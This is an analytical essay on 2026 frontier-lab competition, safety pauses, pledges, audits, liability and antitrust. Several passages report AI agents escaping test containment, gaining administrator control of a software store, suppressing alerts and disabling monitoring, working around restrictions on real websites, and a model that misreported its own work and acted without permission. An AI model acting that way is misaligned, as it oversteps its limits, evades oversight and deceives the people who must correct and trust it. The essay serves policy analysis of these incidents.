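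In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first message between agents to May 12. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the software store. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and others getting online when they shouldn't have. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced the alarm to ExploitGym, saw that agents were using the store to communicate and move through the network, and advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

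On July 4, the agents' traffic crashed the store. The next day, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. Staff took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and restarted the cybersecurity tests on July 7. On July 8, the agents found another way out. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

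The timeline does not show why staff restarted the tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over part of the network. The decision looks hasty, and OpenAI had also saved computing power by closely monitoring only the work it considered most dangerous, but there are explanations that don't involve rivals. The people in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the message board, much as NASA's reviewers did not know what the engineers knew. Models often exploit loopholes in tests, so the staff on call may have come to see this as normal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had sometimes rewarded its models in training for getting around obstacles in unintended ways.

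Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests, so the problem isn't unique to OpenAI. But shared ignorance could explain it just as well as shared pressure. The role of competition is still an inference here, and a weaker one than for the shortened tests. Messages between OpenAI staff on June 27 and July 6 might show whether anyone wanted to wait and, if so, why others disagreed.

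### California's lawsuit

Such messages could become evidence in court. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that it had knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta considers the company a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the community. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from risky ones.

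Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*) and one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The court has not ruled on these allegations. If Bonta proves that OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate, ignorance will no longer be a good explanation for the restart on July 7. He would still have to show what the company hoped to gain before anyone could blame competition.

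OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major lab had identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The complaint about being singled out may be fair, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was careful enough. If competition makes every lab less careful, we should expect every lab to have this problem.

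Bonta also relies on OpenAI's own disclosures. In October, for example, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. A lab that publishes such findings may give prosecutors more evidence than a rival that stays silent, which is a competitive reason to say less. METR's investigators wrote that they were also aware that criticising OpenAI might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

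### Five decisions to hold back

Labs also held back in 2026, sometimes while their rivals carried on. The table shows how long five such decisions lasted and what the companies kept doing.

| Decision | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic keeps Claude Mythos Preview from general release | About nine weeks, until it released a model of the same class | Use by selected organisations, and development of other models |
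| OpenAI pauses some training in August | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold for longer | Smaller training runs, other research and customer products |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | Sales of existing models |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent for that model, but a successor came out in November | Sales of GPT-6 Astra, and work on more capable models |
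| Anthropic suspends live internet access in internal evaluations | Announced on October 9 | Training and sales |

### OpenAI's pauses

The August pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the break-in and Astra's hacking ability, the same two reasons given for rewriting the company's safety policy. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety.

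The rules for Critical models in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework pushed it toward a pause. Written policies can therefore affect what a lab does, at least when the lab admits that a model may have crossed a threshold. Four days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI paused anyway, whereas a company that believed restraint was pointless unless its rivals joined in would have kept training.

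OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not give a total. Experts who spoke to Fortune estimated that the computing power used to investigate the break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even $15 million is only 0.0015% of the trillion-dollar valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking. Extra monitoring was a continuing expense, and the lost time probably mattered more than the investigation or the monitoring.

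However, OpenAI did not lose much time. Axios reports that the company released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, just over two weeks after announcing the pause. It had been training Astra's more powerful successor since August 28. That didn't necessarily break the pause, which applied to particular kinds of work, but it shows how much of the company's work continued.

Holding back could also help OpenAI keep its staff. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would leave without a pause. If he is right, safety-minded staff had some power over the company, even if managers did not share their fears, because losing them would be expensive.

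OpenAI paused training in September because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) attributes the access to a gap in the system that filters internet addresses, and reports that OpenAI's mechanism for stopping the model failed. This happened two months after the first break-in and a month after the company had promised better isolation.

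The direct loss was 11 days of work on OpenAI's most capable models. It may have been partly offset, because chips that aren't training a model can sometimes serve customers, and OpenAI was short of chips. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan earlier that month because it lacked computing power. The restrictions that followed will last longer than the pause. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

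### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due to reach customers in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

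Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Unlike with the flattering update to GPT-4o, the tests measured the fault, so the objectors had numbers to support their case.

OpenAI gave up the money it had spent on the model and whatever it would have earned from an October launch. But customers don't want an agent that lies about its work and does things they haven't approved, so releasing it could have damaged the business too. The company moved its effort to future models it expected to be more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so cancelling the release delayed OpenAI's next improvement by only weeks.

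### Restraint at Anthropic

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the alarm this caused in the US government. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

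For those nine weeks, Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model, though no public disaster had forced it to. Its lead over rivals was probably large enough to allow this. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. If Anthropic's rivals were following the trend, the nine weeks used up less than a third of its lead. Anthropic also earned goodwill from the organisations it helped, and avoided the blame it would have faced if criminals had used the model to attack them.

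Anthropic's record on pausing is less clear. In August it publicly rejected the need for a pause, but Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but it suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

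The suspension was probably a smaller sacrifice than any of the other decisions. Some tests become less realistic without the internet, and staff have to build imitation websites or do without. But Anthropic could still train and sell models. The suspension also came shortly before the company's stock market listing, when another incident on a government website would have been particularly unwelcome.

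### Whether any lab has given up its position

Three of these decisions followed incidents in which a model reached or acted on systems it was supposed to leave alone. The other two, about Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra, followed internal tests, so they are better evidence that a lab will act on a warning before anyone gets hurt. But both were decisions about releases, and a lab can still use an unreleased model for research. Withholding one product therefore gives up less than stopping the work that leads to the next.

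The risk of legal action may have encouraged caution. In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding more information about the break-in, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reports. The subpoena came after the first pause was announced, and California sued after all five decisions, so neither can have caused the decisions that preceded it. But company lawyers could have anticipated the risk. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares, and investors dislike such surprises.

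A large lead makes restraint easier, as it apparently did with Mythos, but it doesn't seem essential. OpenAI paused in August while its closest rival insisted that it didn't need to. No interruption to training or release lasted longer than about nine weeks, apart from the cancellation of one model that OpenAI soon replaced. In their July letter, lab employees cited "intense competitive pressure" as a reason no company could slow down alone. The pauses show that a company can slow down briefly, which is compatible with that letter.

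A company that cared only about its own value might have made the same decisions. Suppose a two-week pause lowers its value by 1%. The pause is worth it if it reduces the chance of a ruinous scandal by more than one percentage point. In Kovařík's example, by contrast, caution loses the company a fifth of its market share. No lab is known to have lost nearly that much through its decisions in 2026, so those decisions don't show what a lab would do if safety required such a large loss.

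In the closest known case, Anthropic had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Dario Amodei told TIME in 2024 that he had held it back partly because he feared starting a race. By waiting, Anthropic gave up the chance to introduce the public to chatbots, and ChatGPT became the household name. This account comes from the company itself, and a small start-up might have had trouble serving millions of users anyway. But if the account is accurate, Anthropic sacrificed a valuable position for safety without a public incident or lawsuit forcing it to. The race started anyway when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude four months later.

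## How joint commitments and law can change the incentives

Anthropic gave up a valuable position in 2022 by holding Claude back. Nothing obliged OpenAI to wait as well, and it went ahead, as the replacement argument predicts. But whether other companies go ahead depends partly on what they have promised one another and what the law allows, and people can change both.

### Conditional pledges

A conditional pledge binds nobody until enough parties have joined. Suppose three labs would each prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each fears slowing down alone. The table shows one lab's payoffs, using invented numbers.

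| Situation | Payoff |
|---|---|
| All three labs slow down | 6 |
| This lab races while both others slow down | 5 |
| This lab races and so does at least one other | 3 |
| This lab slows down while at least one other races | 0 |

Without an agreement, the lab needs to be very sure that both rivals will slow down before it does so itself. If it thinks each has an independent chance r of slowing, then slowing is worth 6r² and racing is worth 5r² + 3(1 − r²). Slowing is better only if r² is more than 0.75, so r must be above about 87%. A lab that gives each rival an 80% chance of slowing down will race. The other two may reason the same way, although all three would prefer that everyone slow down.

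Now suppose the labs can sign a pledge to slow down that takes effect only when all three have signed. If a rival refuses, a lab that signed can still race and gets 3, as it would have without signing. If everyone signs, it gets 6. Signing can't leave a lab worse off, so it no longer has to guess what the others will do.

Some American states have made a pledge of this kind, agreeing to give their electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the national popular vote, but only once the member states together hold a majority of electoral votes. Until then, a state gives up nothing by joining. The first state joined in 2007 and the agreement has still not taken effect, so a pledge with a demanding trigger can take a very long time to come into force.

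The conditional commitments in Anthropic's safety policy depend on Anthropic's own judgment of what its competitors are doing, rather than on a shared trigger. If two labs each promised to be careful once the other was, both could wait forever, whereas a shared trigger makes them start at the same time.

Labs also need a reason to keep a pledge after it takes effect. Suppose that racing while the others slow down is worth 8 instead of 5, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab should still sign, because refusing leaves everyone racing. But once the pledge is in force, a lab that secretly races gets 8 if nobody notices. If the others catch it with probability q and start racing again, cheating is worth 8(1 − q) + 3q. Honesty is better only if q is more than 0.4. A fine of 5 for labs caught cheating would lower that threshold to 0.2. If nobody can detect breaches, the pledge is worthless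 when the payoff is 8. Even with the payoffs in the table, each lab would again have to be 87% sure that each rival will slow down.

A fourth lab that stays out of the pledge causes a different problem. Suppose it is a year behind the other three. If they go at half speed, it catches up after two years, when they have made one year's progress. If they go at quarter speed, it catches up after 16 months, when they have made four months' progress. Either way, they gain an extra year to work on safety. At any reduced speed, the time gained equals their lead, provided the fourth lab keeps up its own pace. It may slow down too, since followers learn from leaders, as DeepSeek did from OpenAI's o1. Once it catches up, the three need a way out of the pledge, or they will be stuck with the worst payoff in the table.

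### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On July 28, 2026, employees of several competing labs published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research and that AI capabilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control them.

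The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party, but they did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day and 1,324 by early August, when the programmer Willison wrote about it. They included Dario Amodei and several of his Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* and Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). Axios reported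 that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the statement was not purely an employee protest.

Mowshowitz reproduces a count from the first evening that compares signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's, and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. He noted that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing. These percentages are far too low to show that most staff agreed, though employees who didn't sign may not have disagreed, since many people never sign anything. Senior researchers were also much more likely to sign than the average employee. According to a copy of the list that akrolsmir saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 267 of the first 1,134 signatories were anonymous. Nearly a quarter therefore preferred not to attach their names even to a statement that their employers' leaders had signed.

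Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied, "It is their company. They could just stop." This objection has some force against the chief executives who signed, because they could stop, at least for a while, as OpenAI did a few weeks later. But a person can consistently want a joint slowdown and refuse to slow down alone, like the labs in the example. Such a person would also want to build whatever would make a joint slowdown possible. John Schulman, the former OpenAI researcher who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like labs to start designing these mechanisms before the government gets involved.

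Schulman also gave the best argument for the statement, that it would help create common knowledge. Traders in the vaccine experiment thought too badly of one another because they saw only what the others did. A researcher at OpenAI who has seen the list knows that hundreds of people at Anthropic share her worry, and they know that she knows. But signing didn't commit anyone to refuse work. Employees could write a conditional pledge of their own. In the earlier example of ten engineers, where four refusals would stop a project, a trusted outsider could collect promises to refuse and reveal the names only once four people had promised.

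### The letter on military use

An earlier letter had asked companies to make a bigger sacrifice. In February 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their own leaders to refuse the same demands. They argued that the government was trying to make each company fear that another would give in, which could work only if none of them knew where the others stood.

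Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI quickly announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said the agreement respected the same two limits, but critics doubted that its wording would enforce them. In September a federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

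The letter may have influenced the terms OpenAI asked for, but it did not keep the companies to a common position. Its signatories had described the problem correctly but could not bind the companies. A company that refused would immediately lose a customer, whose business another company could take by accepting. The July statement required no such sacrifice, so the companies' endorsements of it are weaker evidence of what they would do when holding back is expensive.

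### Proposals from the labs' leaders

Jakub Pachocki (2026), who warned about scaling at maximum speed in *An Alien Mind*, also wrote there that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry established shared "safety bars". These are requirements a developer must meet before continuing. He wanted them to grow out of the labs' own safety policies and become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them.

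In the same essay, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI concentrates on getting AI to improve AI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but that researchers probably should not collectively choose to greatly accelerate such research. He thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against other people's AI, but he warned that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

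A week after Pachocki's essay, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. That step would help most with detecting breaches, and Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

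In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and especially to letting Amodei lead the effort. He points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown could stop its rivals from catching up. Even so, Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies were behind, both responded favourably.

In a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains how Anthropic has tried to influence its rivals. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, though he is describing his own success and doesn't name the practices. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic's safety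 policy leaves that effect out of its comparison with competitors.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) set out OpenAI's proposal that labs compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores, although he knew this would show competitors where the company stood. Labs could then adopt common limits and promise not to go below each one until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

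Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. These gaps matter because the pledge in the three-lab example fails if q is too low, and OpenAI's proposal so far specifies nothing that would determine q.

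Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw drawbacks in using this one as a limit. This measure describes a model after pretraining and misses the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A lab that had reached the limit could keep improving its models with more reinforcement learning. This is Holmström and Milgrom's problem of measured and unmeasured work, applied to a whole company. Still, two rivals have now published figures that labs normally keep secret, and the second did so in response to the first.

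The broadest joint commitment so far is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. Sharing alerts could make later agreements easier to monitor, but the text gives a lab little reason to race less.

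### The labs' lobbying

Williams and Freund argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign for regulation. The labs' record on this is mixed. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and yearly outside audits for the largest models and let the state sue developers. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that Congress should set the rules. Anthropic asked for changes, including removing the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and later judged that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its drawbacks. More than a hundred current and former employees of frontier labs urged the governor to sign the bill, but he vetoed it.

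The same disagreement returned in 2026. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards that September. The same month, Alex Bores accused OpenAI of fighting audit requirements in Massachusetts and other states, and wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists "to do the very opposite", according to Axios. OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, admitted that the company didn't yet have a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public and said he wanted one.

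OpenAI could believe that one federal or international rule is better than fifty state rules. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on September 21, proposed common measurements and a shared procedure for reporting incidents. But if a company opposes rules that are about to pass and supports ones that may never exist, it stays unregulated in the meantime. OpenAI's late support for California's auditing bill, which some employees had pushed for, is better evidence of sincerity because the bill was close to becoming law.

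Anthropic faced a similar complaint in October, when Politico published a confidential bill the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and model evaluators would not need a license. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

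The following month, Amodei published an outline of legislation that included outside audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Without the new text of the bill, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic will lobby for the outline or for something closer to the leaked draft.

### Protection for people who report dangers

Whistleblower law changes the incentives of employees directly and, through them, the incentives of companies. If reporting a breach is less likely to end an engineer's career, she is more likely to report it, and a lab that is considering cheating has to expect to be caught more often. In 2024, when people had recently learned of OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, employees were already asking for protection from retaliation in a letter covered by the South China Morning Post.

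California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, grants some of this protection. A frontier developer may not punish certain employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or their managers that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this, not proof. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

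SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That would probably exclude a pretraining researcher like Coxon, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law. SB 53 also limits who may receive a report, and its list does not include journalists, other labs or private evaluators such as METR. So the Act might not have helped the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, even if everything they said was true.

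Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend protection across the country. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and reports of serious dangers as well as broken laws. Companies could not use employment contracts to make people give up these rights. An employee who won her case could get her job back and twice her lost pay. But that might not make up for lost shares, which could have been worth far more than her salary, and a court could not make her former colleagues willing to work with her.

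### Outside audits

Auditors also raise the chance of detecting a breach, and they don't depend on an employee being brave enough to report it. Suppose auditors would catch 25% of secret races, and staff would report a quarter of those the auditors missed. In the example above, honesty is worthwhile only if q exceeds 0.4, so neither would be enough alone. Together they would catch about 44%, which is enough.

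An audit is worth little if the auditor wants to please the company. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that tested this with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants then polluted less.

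The lesson about who hires the auditor should also apply to AI, although a model's danger is harder to measure than pollution. METR could study the Hugging Face break-in only within dates that OpenAI had set. Anthropic voluntarily gives evaluators much wider access, but it can still end the arrangement. A law that let a public body choose the evaluators would take that option away from every lab at once.

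### Making labs pay for near misses

A lab can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the lab is worth. As a partial solution, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed awarding extra damages when a lab causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The lab would then pay for that risk while it still has the money.

Suppose a lab is worth 100. Each year, its careless practices create a 10% chance of a minor break-in that does 1 of damage, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that does 100,000. The expected annual harm is 0.1 from break-ins and 1 from disaster. With ordinary damages for break-ins, the lab expects to pay only 0.1 a year. If a court adds 10 to the damages for each break-in, the lab expects to pay 1.1, which equals the total expected harm. But if the chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000, the court would have to add 1,000, ten times what the lab is worth.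 This kind of liability therefore works for small risks of catastrophe but fails for large ones, where only a rule against going ahead would work.

Courts would also have to estimate how likely an unprecedented disaster had been. A lab that expected to pay heavily for near misses would have a reason to hide them, so liability needs to be combined with mandatory reporting and whistleblower protections.

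### Antitrust law

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they sell, because such agreements are usually meant to raise prices. An agreement among labs to delay their best models could look much the same to a court. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, named antitrust as one difficulty of a joint slowdown, and Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

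Good intentions may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that companies can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, because the law rests on the assumption that competition is beneficial. A lab that defended an agreement with its competitors by saying that racing makes AI dangerous would be making nearly the same argument as the engineers.

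The labs have more room to cooperate than this suggests. Courts usually treat safety standards more leniently than agreements on price or output, and sharing information about security incidents is very different from fixing prices. Each lab may also decide on its own to respect a published limit. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as a measure that labs could use individually. But a pledge that takes effect when the third lab signs is hard to describe as three separate decisions. The condition that removes the fear of slowing down alone therefore also increases the legal risk.

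Governments can remove the antitrust risk. Congress could pass an exemption, or it could require the slowdown, since companies don't break antitrust law by obeying a safety law. The Defense Production Act already lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. A company that cites antitrust as its reason for not coordinating could publicly ask for the same kind of approval.

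### Rivals in other countries

American law doesn't bind labs in China. The Next Web reports that when the July statement appeared, the economist Christian Catalini asked why China would hold back just because American labs did. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026) reports that China has called the campaign a "Cold War tactic". China may suspect that the leading labs want to preserve their lead, as Karpf suspects of Anthropic.

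Catalini's question is a good reason not to promise an indefinite slowdown without China, but a weaker reason to reject any slowdown. If American labs are six months ahead, they can spend up to six months on safety work before they lose the lead, and longer if Chinese developers depend on copying them. A domestic rule would also stop American labs from racing one another, and most of the pressure they describe comes from that race. The incident hotline the two governments plan would be a small start on detection.

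The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave reluctant countries a reason to join. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Members then stopped trading the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so each new member made staying out more expensive. An agreement on AI could use trade in advanced chips in a similar way, because few companies can make them. But Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. If China would face the same restrictions whether or not it joined, they would give it no reason to join.
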